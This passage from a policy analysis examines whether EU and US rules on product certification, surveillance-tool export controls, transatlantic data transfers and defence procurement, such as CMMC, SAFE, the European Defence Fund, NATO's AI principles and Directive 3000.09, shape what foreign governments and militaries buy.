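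The scheme has since grown well beyond these countries. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* lists 16 countries whose certificates Germany recognises, including India, Malaysia and Turkey. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports that Cyprus joined in 2025 as a country that accepts certificates but doesn't issue them. An American company can also choose where to apply. For example, Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) has certified Microsoft's Windows 11.

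The certificate helps companies sell abroad, but this is not the Brussels Effect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* describes mutual recognition as giving developers access to the global marketplace wherever they certify their products. A company generally doesn't need a certificate to sell software to the public, though. Governments wanted certificates for their own purchases, and then agreed to accept foreign ones. Companies wanted to avoid a second evaluation, which gave governments a reason to agree.

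There was no defence exclusion because defence agencies were the first customers, and they are still important ones. According to Rolf's *US NIAP Overview* (2025), the American scheme exists partly to make tested commercial products available for national security systems. A certified commercial firewall can therefore protect an army's network as well as a bank's.

According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, governments recognize each other's certificates only at the two lowest of seven assurance levels, or at somewhat higher ones if the product meets a specification that the member countries developed together. A government that needs more assurance can require its own tests. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also tells buyers to consider other factors, including a product's country of origin.

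The certificate spread without a matching improvement in security. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. Evaluators had asked for extensive design documents, which some companies wrote only to satisfy them. Almada and Radu worry that the AI Act could create similar false assurance.

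### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Some companies sell intrusion software, which exploits flaws that other companies are trying to fix. It gets into a phone or computer without the owner noticing, and can then copy messages or switch on the microphone. The customers are mostly police forces and intelligence agencies. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European and American companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments that arrested and tortured their opponents.

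The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to intrusion software to their dual-use list in 2013. The controls cover systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The EU added the same controls to its own list in 2014.

Bromley and Brockmann give the years in which governments listed each kind of surveillance tool:

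| Tool | Wassenaar | EU | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that intercepts mobile phones | 2012 | 2013 | 2013 |
| Intrusion software | 2013 | 2014 | 2014 |
| Systems that monitor internet traffic | 2013 | 2014 | 2014 |
| Monitoring centres that combine intercepted data | 2019 | 2020 | 2015 |
| Digital forensics systems | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Data retention systems | Not listed | Not listed | 2015 |

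The EU usually adopted controls a year after Wassenaar did. Germany controlled monitoring centres four years before Wassenaar, so a national rule may sometimes have influenced the international list, though the dates alone can't show whether it did. By 2021, neither the EU nor Wassenaar had adopted Germany's control on data retention systems.

The entry also reached countries outside Wassenaar that copy the EU's list, such as Singapore. *Dual use export controls* (Stewart and Bauer, 2015) calls the EU's rules "a de facto international standard" for this reason, although in Bradford's terms the spread is de jure.

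### Why American researchers objected

The United States had agreed to the 2013 entry but did not put it into force immediately. In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export the listed items to any country except Canada. The draft received more than 250 comments, most of them critical.

Security researchers objected because attack and defence use much the same knowledge. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a Taiwanese company's router. To convince the company, she writes a small program that exploits the flaw and sends it to Taiwan with an explanation. Under a broad reading of the draft, she could have needed a licence for the explanation. The company's customers, including armies, would have stayed vulnerable while she waited for it.

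In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so manufacturers can fix them, because it found Japan's version of the intrusion-tool control too hard to comply with. European governments had applied the same control since 2014 without a comparable public dispute, perhaps because they interpreted it more narrowly.

BIS abandoned the draft, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. BIS issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. An exception allows most exports without a licence but sets stricter limits on exports to government customers in countries that the United States considers a risk.

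The EU had controlled intrusion software for more than seven years before the United States did. American companies sold products in Europe throughout that time, but there is no sign that this led them to press for the European rule at home. They campaigned against the American version. Their campaign led to exemptions, which entered EU law when the Commission updated its list to match Wassenaar's, so American objections changed the European rule on this point.

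### The surveillance clauses of 2021

In 2016 the European Commission proposed going further than Wassenaar, with a separate EU list of surveillance tools, a catch-all control for unlisted tools, and more attention to human rights in licensing decisions. The European Parliament supported the plan, but member states resisted, and the 2021 version of the Dual-Use Regulation was a compromise.

The regulation's catch-all control covers unlisted surveillance tools that may help a foreign government repress its people or commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it that a tool carries this risk. If the exporter's own checks reveal the risk, it must inform the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

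When one member state applies the catch-all control to a tool, the EU publishes the details if all the others say within 60 working days that they want to do the same. This could create a common EU list, but any member state can veto an addition.

The definition limits the clauses further, because it covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Some members of the European Parliament wanted the EU to control face-recognition systems, but a company can say that it designed its system to open office doors. The definition will also miss many general-purpose AI tools, such as a model that can summarise any text, including intercepted messages.

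Unlike the AI Act, these controls do not exempt sales to foreign armies and intelligence agencies, the customers that worried legislators most. But a Greek company needs no export licence to sell spyware to the Greek police, because the sale is domestic. EU governments have accepted limits on what their companies sell abroad, but not the same limits on what their own agencies buy.

### What licensing figures show

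The 2021 regulation requires the EU to publish yearly figures on applications to export surveillance tools, by item, country of origin and destination. Governments can withhold commercial secrets and information about national security. Bromley and Brockmann warn that the financial value of licences is a poor measure of how carefully governments apply the rules. They would rather know what each item was, who would use it and for what.

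Earlier figures suggest that governments rarely refused licences. In 2017 the news website The Correspondent asked all 28 EU governments about licences for surveillance technology. The 17 that answered had granted 317 and refused 14, an approval rate of about 96%.

The number of refusals is weaker evidence of lax control than it looks. It understates the controls' effect, because a company that expects a refusal may not apply, and officials can informally discourage it from applying. The figures also leave out illegal exports and don't show whether the approved customers were, for example, the Swiss police or a dictatorship's security service. Even so, they make it unlikely that the 2014 listing stopped most of the trade.

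### Vendors that moved or closed

An export control applies to companies in a particular place, and Bradford's theory predicts that rules will be less effective when the companies they target can move. Spyware companies can move more easily than most because they have small staffs, no factories and, compared with a phone manufacturer, few customers in the EU.

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, could export under a general permission until 2016, when Italy withdrew the permission and the company began to need a separate licence for each country outside the EU. A new owner took over in 2019 and renamed the business Memento Labs. The control probably made sales harder, but hackers had also published the company's emails and source code in 2015, and that leak would have driven away customers even without the control.

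The Munich-based FinFisher group filed for insolvency in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating it. In 2023, prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. These charges are the clearest sign that the European export control had some force, since prosecutors could not have brought them without it.

Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, is harder to tie to a single country. Its business shifted from Cyprus to Greece after the Cypriot police investigated a surveillance van in 2019. In March 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the group's companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. All of these countries except North Macedonia are in the EU and have the same export regulation, but each national authority makes its own licensing decisions. The Greek government has admitted licensing the export of Predator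 to Madagascar.

The United States had more effect than the EU on NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. In November 2021 it put NSO on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it with listed technology or even ordinary computers. The same month, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. NSO depended on American technology and Israel depended on American goodwill, and neither was trying to keep access to European customers.

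## Legal record: EU data-transfer rules and US intelligence agencies

In October 2022 the US government changed the rules for its own intelligence agencies so that American companies could keep receiving personal data from Europe. This is the strongest apparent case of market access affecting national security. American technology companies sold their products in Europe, though the agencies sold nothing there, and the EU's highest court had twice struck down the arrangements that let the companies receive European data.

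### Why spying affects a data transfer

Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. Without this adequacy decision, a company needs another legal basis, usually a standard contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

A contract can't fully protect transferred data, because an American company has to obey a lawful order from the US government even if it has promised its customers in Ireland otherwise. The GDPR therefore requires the Commission to consider a country's laws on defence and national security, and its officials' access to personal data, before making an adequacy decision.

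This rule formally restricts data leaving the EU, as an export control would, but in practice it works much like a condition of market access, because a social network run from California can hardly serve Europeans without receiving their data.

### The Schrems judgments

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed documents about American surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had approved such transfers in 2000 under the Safe Harbour scheme.

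In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice struck down the European Commission's approval of Safe Harbour, a framework for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. The court held that adequate protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Safe Harbour let American national security requirements override its privacy principles, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge US surveillance in court.

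The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The US State Department appointed an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework* recounts that the Court struck down Privacy Shield too, in *Schrems II* (2020). The Court found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson lacked independence and could not bind US intelligence agencies.

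Companies kept transferring data after both judgments, mostly under standard contracts. The Court had left these contracts valid but required companies to stop a transfer if the destination country's law made the contract's promises worthless. In May 2023 the Irish regulator applied this condition to Meta, Facebook's owner, fining it €1.2 billion and giving it about five months to stop sending Facebook users' data to the United States. Meta had already warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe.

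### What Executive Order 14086 changed

eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* describes Biden's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) as a response to the two judgments. The order covers signals intelligence, which means intercepted communications and other electronic signals.

| Subject | Before the order | Since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for collection | "As tailored as feasible", under a 2014 directive by President Obama | Necessary for an approved intelligence priority, and proportionate to it |
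| Permitted purposes | A list of six, for data collected in bulk | A list of twelve for all signals intelligence, and a shorter one for bulk data |
| Europeans' complaints | An ombudsperson who could not bind the agencies | An intelligence official and then a review court, both able to bind the agencies |
| Bulk collection | Allowed | Allowed if targeted collection can't reasonably obtain the information |
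| Section 702 | Allows collection of foreigners' communications without a warrant | Same statute, with the order's safeguards added |

The NSA, the FBI and other agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

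The complaints process is the newest part. A woman in France who suspects that an American agency has read her email, for example, can complain to the French data protection authority, which passes the complaint to Washington. She doesn't have to prove that anyone collected her data. A civil liberties officer for the intelligence agencies investigates and can order an agency to delete data it collected unlawfully.

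The woman then receives a standard reply saying that the officer either found no violation or ordered a remedy, but not which. She can appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, where three judges examine the file and a special advocate argues for her interests. She never sees the evidence, and the judges' answer doesn't reveal the outcome either. noyb, the data-protection campaign and litigation group that Schrems founded, objects in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that this "court" is an executive body inside the US Justice Department.

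The limits on collection protect people of every nationality, but only people from "qualifying states" can use the complaints process (ExecutiveGov, 2022). To qualify, a country must allow commercial transfers of personal data to the United States, or be expected to. A European lawsuit therefore gave people from other countries some protection, but no access to the review court.

### The third agreement and the Latombe case

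The Commission accepted the new safeguards and adopted a third adequacy decision, known as the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. The decision came before Meta's deadline, so Meta could keep transferring data. More than 3,700 companies and other organisations had joined the framework by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

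Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

The General Court dismissed Latombe's challenge to the Data Privacy Framework on 3 September 2025. It noted that only the US Attorney General could remove the review court's judges, and only for cause (PPC Land, *EU court dismisses challenge to US Data Privacy Framework in Latombe case*). It also held that the review court's power to examine bulk collection afterwards satisfied *Schrems II* (Mondaq, *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed*).

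The ruling is weak evidence about American protections today. The General Court assessed them as they stood "on the date of adoption" of the Commission's decision, as quoted in Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data transfer framework*. It therefore did not rule on anything the Trump administration did in 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

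### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, helps check whether the intelligence agencies follow the order. This work includes an annual review, according to The Record. The board normally has five members and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed its three Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member.

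Two of the fired Democrats sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that President Trump had broken the law by firing them (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). The appeals court suspended the judge's order in July (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). It then paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which is about the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir.*, 2025).

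On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* summarises the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the appeals court to side with the two Democrats.

Although the board lacks a quorum, its staff continue to publish reports. In September 2025 they completed a *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (PCLOB, 2025), which covers the agencies' new procedures under the order. The board can therefore still examine the agencies, but civil liberties groups no longer regard it as independent.

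The *Slaughter* ruling also affects the FTC's role in enforcing the privacy promises of companies in the framework. noyb wants the Commission to withdraw its adequacy decision, which by noyb's count refers to the FTC 259 times. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked for a review. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, replied at a conference that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. That is a fair description of the FTC's role, but a president who can fire members of any independent agency can also fire members of the board that oversees the intelligence agencies.

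### Did Europe change American security law?

The order's contents are good evidence of European influence. The Court objected that American surveillance was not limited to what was necessary and that Europeans could not complain to an independent body with the power to bind the agencies. The order addresses both objections, using some of the Court's own terms. It also ties the complaints process to commercial data transfers, which would be odd if the United States had only wanted to treat foreigners better.

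But some of the change began without the Court. President Obama issued a directive giving foreigners limited protection in January 2014, more than a year before *Schrems I*, after Snowden's disclosures had angered Americans and allied governments. The later order strengthened rules that the United States had already started to write.

Congress has also paid more attention to Americans' privacy than to Europeans'. When it renewed Section 702 in 2024, its reforms focused largely on the FBI. Nextgov reports that FBI searches for Americans' information fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. No comparable public figure shows that the order has reduced what the agencies collect about Europeans.

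Section 702 expired in June 2026 because Congress failed to renew it, not because of a European judgment. *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction in Congress* (CBS News, 2026) reported debate over what a lapse would change, so the expiry may not have stopped data collection. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that by November its supporters wanted to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

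The order is also easy to revoke, and noyb points out that President Trump could change it at any time without a vote in Congress. The order lets a president add new purposes for surveillance and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

So far, though, Trump has kept the order. In July 2026 Williams met the EU's justice commissioner to discuss the board's "continuing role" under it, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Revoking the order would put the data transfers at risk, which may be why it has outlasted Biden's presidency. The Trump administration removed most of the board despite the same risk, and the Commission did not suspend the transfers in response.

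The order exists largely because of European pressure. The order gave Europeans a new procedure and made the agencies rewrite their internal rules, but there is little public evidence that it changed what they collect.

This is also a single case, and it is well known because the United States made concessions. The TikTok case is less encouraging. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined the company €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China and gave it six months to comply or stop the transfers. There is no sign that China changed its intelligence laws as a result.

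### Europe's own agencies

American critics object that the EU holds the United States to a standard that its own member states do not have to meet. If a French intelligence service taps a cable itself, EU data protection law mostly does not apply, because national security remains each member state's responsibility. A company in Berlin can send data to Paris without checking what French intelligence services may do with it.

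European intelligence agencies face some legal limits. The Court of Justice has ruled on telecoms data, and the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, hears complaints about interception. But neither court can cut off commercial data transfers to France on the grounds that French surveillance is excessive. The American order slightly reduces this double standard, because a country qualifies for the complaints process only if its own signals intelligence rules protect Americans' data appropriately.

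The EU's exemption for its own intelligence agencies weakens its moral case, but the EU still put effective pressure on the United States by making commercial data transfers depend on the conduct of American agencies. The AI Act's military exclusion therefore does not by itself explain why the Act puts no similar pressure on foreign armies. The Act also lacks a rule that makes market access depend on a foreign government's security policy.

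### Why the pressure worked, and what the AI Act lacks

The United States stood to lose a lot of business. When Biden signed the order, the White House described data flows as critical to a $7.1 trillion economic relationship. American authorities can demand data from an American company even if it stores the data in Frankfurt, so companies could not have solved the problem by offering separate versions for Europe. They needed their government to change its rules, which gave them a strong reason to lobby.

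The Court of Justice could threaten this business and was more willing to do so than the Commission. The Commission approved both of the arrangements that the Court struck down, and it has kept the third in force although the American oversight board has lost its quorum. Many European companies depend on American cloud services, so suspending transfers would hurt them too. Judges do not negotiate trade agreements, and Schrems was able to bring the issue before them with a complaint about his own Facebook account.

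The United States also conceded fairly little. It kept Section 702 and bulk collection, and in return for new procedures its companies regained an easy legal basis for transfers. If the Court had insisted on an end to bulk collection, the government might have preferred to let companies keep struggling with standard contracts.

The AI Act gives the EU less leverage over military AI than the data-transfer rules give it over US intelligence agencies, because the Act's leverage is only commercial. Large American developers want European civilian customers and also sell to the US military, but they can sell a model in Europe without the Commission assessing how the Pentagon uses AI. A regulator can act against a model that breaks the Act's civilian rules, but not because a foreign army uses the same model without human oversight. The Act has no provision that a complainant like Max Schrems could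 use to challenge that military use.

EU data protection law comes closer to regulating military AI than the AI Act does. If the NSA, which is part of the US Defense Department, feeds intercepted European emails into a language model, the order's rules on handling personal data should still apply to those emails. Those rules limit how long the agency keeps the data and whom it shares the data with, but don't require it to test the model.

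A future EU law could make EU market access for a country's civilian AI products depend on that country's rules for military AI. If the EU required the country's army to keep records of its AI systems' decisions, the cost would be modest, and the government might agree in order to protect its technology companies. It would be much less likely to accept a confirmation step that slows down its air defences.

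## Purchasing rules: what defence ministries require of suppliers

A defence ministry that wants a safeguard in its software can require it in the contract. The AI Act's military exclusion doesn't prevent this. For example, the French army could demand the same record-keeping that the Act requires of a hospital's supplier, and its supplier might then sell that version of the software to other armies.

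A defence ministry's purchasing conditions affect only companies that want to sell to it, but those can be most of an industry. The conditions that ministries publish mostly concern how suppliers protect information and where their parts come from, though a few concern what AI may do.

### CMMC: the supplier's own computers

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is an American scheme for checking that defence suppliers protect government information. It covers the supplier's computer systems, not the product. A company that makes drone motors, for example, has to control who can open the drawings.

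Contracts already required most of the security measures before CMMC, which adds proof that the supplier has taken them. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *DoD Issues Final Rule Establishing CMMC Program*, the scheme applies to contractors and subcontractors that handle federal contract information or controlled unclassified information on their own systems. Federal contract information is non-public information about a contract, while controlled unclassified information is more sensitive and includes many technical drawings. Schwabe's *DOD Contractors* sets out the requirements for CMMC's highest level.

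| Level | What it protects | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, against the most capable attackers | The same 110, plus 24 more | A Defense Department assessment centre, every three years |

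The contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) bars officials from awarding a contract to a company that lacks the level the contract requires. A main contractor must check any subcontractor that will receive the protected information before hiring it, and subcontractors must do the same with theirs. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt, so the Pentagon can buy a standard software package without asking its maker for a certificate.

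The department said that the programme "does not permit partial exemption of assessment requirements for foreign contractors" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2024). One commenter asked whether a Taiwanese body could issue the certificates, and another asked whether the department would accept foreign security standards as equivalent. The department replied that foreign companies could qualify as assessors, but it didn't offer to recognise other countries' standards. Members of the Common Criteria scheme, by contrast, accept one another's certificates.

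Suppose a Norwegian company makes missile parts from controlled American drawings and needs level 2. If it secures its whole network, any German army drawings it holds are safer too, although Germany didn't require it. But the company could build an enclave, a separate secure network that it uses only for American work. This is like making a separate version of a product for the American market, and it makes most sense for a company with few American orders.

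The strictest parts of CMMC never came fully into force. The scheme was to rely mainly on self-assessment until November 2026, when certificates from private assessors would become a common condition of level 2 contracts. Foley's *The CMMC Contract Clause Is Here* gives 10 November 2028 as the date when CMMC was to reach all applicable contracts. On 13 July 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase. According to its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), "prohibitive compliance costs" have driven innovative companies out of the defence industry. The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a companion memo told officials to remove the private and government assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. Self-assessments and the underlying security duties remain.

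There might also have been too few assessors. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the department had not documented what it would do if private companies could not carry out enough assessments.

Assessments may not have been the main expense. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, DefenseScoop reported. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells CMMC services, says many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. Companies would have to pay for much of this even without CMMC, because their contracts already require the security measures. In October a task force outlined changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options Hive Systems lists include a narrower restart of the second phase and credit for work done under other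 security frameworks. Such credit could help foreign suppliers. The department had approved none of the options by the end of October.

The world's largest military buyer backed away from a purchasing condition because it feared losing suppliers. It could face the same problem with AI, where few companies make the most capable models and most of their customers are civilians.

If the Norwegian company keeps paying for outside assessments during the suspension, when no contract requires them, it must have another reason, such as a bank or another army that now expects the certificate.

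### SAFE: where the parts come from

Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is an EU programme that offers member states up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, available until the end of 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that is €30 billion a year, about a quarter of what EU governments spent on military equipment in 2025. A government that pays with its own money does not have to meet SAFE's conditions.

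The regulation, which the Council adopted in May 2025, caps components from outside the EU, Ukraine, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein at 35% of the estimated cost of a product's components.

A second condition, often called design authority, applies to the more complex products, including air defence, larger drones and AI. The contractor must be able to change the design without restrictions from a foreign government or company. It must also have the legal authority to remove or replace any component subject to such restrictions.

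For example, a German company might offer an air defence system with €10 million of components. American parts cost €3 million and Japanese parts €400,000, together 34% of the total, so the system passes the first test. Its target-recognition software is built on an American AI model that costs very little. If the developer's licence forbids the company to replace the model, the system fails the second test regardless of the model's price. If the company is allowed to replace it with a French model, the system can pass even while it still uses the American one.

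This matters for safeguards because a usage policy is a restriction imposed by a foreign developer. SAFE doesn't forbid a contractor from using a model with such a policy, but the contractor must be free to drop it. No article of the regulation requires anyone to test an AI system or keep a human in control of it.

SAFE sets looser conditions for civilian products that armies buy. For "other products for defence purposes", governments need only set "appropriate eligibility conditions" that protect the EU's security interests. A chatbot for a ministry's personnel office would probably fall into this group, so SAFE's detailed rules apply least to the general-purpose software most likely to have civilian EU safeguards.

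The ARES Group (2025), a network of defence-industry researchers, describes how the idea of design authority entered EU negotiations. Each new defence programme reopens the argument about companies from NATO countries outside the EU. CMS's *The 35% rule and design authority* (2026) explains that the EU used both conditions again in a smaller programme worth €1.5 billion. So the conditions have spread, but from one EU funding law to the next.

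### Canada pays, Britain doesn't

Canada negotiated an exception in the agreement it signed with the EU on 14 February 2026. Canadian content can make up as much as 80% of a SAFE purchase, according to the Government of Canada's *Agreement between the European Union and Canada concerning participation*. In return, Canada pays €10 million at the start, most of it an advance on later fees, and then 15% of the value of the Canadian content in any purchase that is less than 65% European. On a €100 million contract with 80% Canadian content, the fee would be €12 million.

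Canada had its own reasons to join the EU's defence procurement fund. Its relations with Washington were bad. The Deep Dive's *Canada Joins EU Defense Procurement Fund as First Non-European Partner* also reports that about 75% of Canada's defence procurement depends on American equipment.

Britain's talks with the EU failed in late November 2025 because the two sides could not agree on how much Britain should pay. Canada concluded its own talks shortly afterwards. British companies remained under the ordinary terms, which count their parts towards the 35% limit.

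Both governments were bargaining over a share of the money. Neither had to adopt an EU product rule to get better access, so this was very different from the Brussels Effect.

SAFE may still have changed some products. Three weeks after the Council adopted it, the German manufacturer Rheinmetall and the American company Anduril announced plans for European versions of Anduril's Barracuda missile and Fury combat drone, both of which rely heavily on autonomous software. Producing such weapons in Europe and giving Europeans control over the design would help them qualify under SAFE. But the companies had probably been talking for months, and European governments had wanted local production long before SAFE, so the timing is weak evidence that SAFE prompted the plans.

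If SAFE did influence the plan, it encouraged separate American and European versions of the Fury. The US Air Force has no reason to buy one with European parts. An army in the Middle East or Asia might buy the European version if the United States could not veto its use, just as some satellite operators bought from Thales to avoid ITAR. In that case, the feature that spread would be freedom from American export rules.

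SAFE's pull shouldn't be exaggerated either, because some countries asked for less than expected in the first round. By 2 December 2026, nine EU countries had applied for more than €12.1 billion of the remaining loans, according to The Brussels Times' *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU's Security Action plan* (2026).

### The European Defence Fund's line on autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the European Defence Fund's regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. The fund has a budget of roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027 and pays for joint research and development, mostly by companies from several EU countries.

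The words "the possibility for" make the clause a rule about design. A weapon is eligible if an operator could control its choice of target, even if an army later uses it in a mode where nobody does. The clause also covers only strikes against humans. A drone that finds and destroys unmanned radars by itself isn't covered, and the text is unclear on whether attacking a tank with a crew counts as a strike against humans. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

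The restriction also applies only to grants, so a company that can't get one for a fully autonomous weapon may still develop the weapon for a national ministry or with its own funds.

The clause could affect foreign armies if a company used a grant to develop a drone with a confirmation screen and then exported the drone. A foreign army that wanted faster strikes could ask for a version without the screen, which would be cheap to remove. If the drone had no software for choosing among targets, doing without the operator would be much more expensive, so the exported drone would be more likely to still meet the condition.

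### NATO: shells and principles

NATO has more experience than the EU in getting companies to build military products to a common standard. Its members agree on a technical standard, such as the dimensions of a shell, and each government decides whether to adopt it. Companies follow the standard because defence ministries write it into contracts.

NATO's standards spread beyond the alliance. South Korea isn't a member, but its K9 howitzer fires NATO-standard 155 mm shells, and Poland, Norway and Finland have bought it. Armies that fight together want ammunition they can share. The same need for compatibility led American banks to support weak encryption on their servers.

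The need to operate together puts little pressure on allies to adopt common AI safeguards. Two armies need the same data format to exchange drone video, but one can use the other's video without knowing whether a human checked the software's conclusions. A NATO standard for AI records might spread if allies had to read one another's records after a joint operation, but they have no similar need for a common standard on how carefully developers test their models.

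In 2021 NATO members agreed on six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability includes testing throughout a system's life, and governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover governments' own use of AI, so a supplier has to follow them only if a contract requires it. In 2022 NATO set up a board to turn them into a certification standard, which would be much easier to put in a contract than the principles themselves.

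Several of the AI principles that NATO adopted in 2021, including traceability, reliability and governability, closely resemble the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. NATO's principles don't come from the EU AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. If a Dutch contract asks for a "governable" AI system, the idea may well have reached the Dutch government from the Pentagon through NATO.

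NATO also buys software itself. In March 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders combine intelligence and find targets. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires Palantir to follow any of the six principles.

The European Defence Agency took a more technical approach in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper from May 2025. Experts from governments, industry and research institutes contributed to the paper, which covers testing, certification, human factors and ethics, and reviews existing standards, including civilian ones. It is not binding, but it suggests how the AI Act could influence military AI despite excluding it. If ministries required the same technical standards that companies will use to comply with the Act, one set of tests could serve both military and civilian customers, and companies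 would save less by making a separate military version. This is difficult for now because few of the civilian standards are finished.

### What the Pentagon asks of weapons developers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each target.

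The 2023 text sets more exact engineering requirements. Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.

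Senior officials must also review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before formal development and again before the military uses them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

The directive applies to the Pentagon's own staff, who pass its demands on to companies through specifications and tests. Companies have no direct duties under it. The Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress.

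| Text | Human control | Testing | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate" human judgment over force | Realistic tests, including against an adaptive enemy | The US military, and suppliers through its contracts |
| European Defence Fund | Design must allow meaningful control of strikes against humans | None in the autonomous weapons clause | Projects that take the fund's money |
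| SAFE | None | None | Purchases that use the loans |
| NATO principles | Ability to intervene and switch off | Throughout the system's life | Governments, by political commitment |

The European Defence Fund is stricter than the Pentagon, whose directive allows weapons that attack people without an operator's approval if they pass the review. But the directive gives engineers much more detail about what to build and test, and it applies to a far larger budget. European ministries also have their own policies. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, published a directive on dependable AI in November 2024 that covers both the AI it buys and the AI it builds. These policies don't yet amount to a common European requirement that a supplier could meet with a single design.

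The newest American condition has the opposite effect. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. This language bars suppliers from keeping usage limits stricter than the law, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. A developer with civilian safeguards may have to relax them for one very large military customer. Whether other armies get the relaxed version depends on the same costs as before, but in this case the separate version has already been paid for.

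### Has an AI condition changed what other armies get?

There is no well-documented case in which a purchasing condition on AI testing or human control changed a product sold to another army. The evidence is stronger for security and origin rules. ITAR led Thales to redesign satellites, and CMMC has made foreign subcontractors assess their networks against an American standard. SAFE gives manufacturers a reason to develop European versions, though its effect on products is still hard to show.

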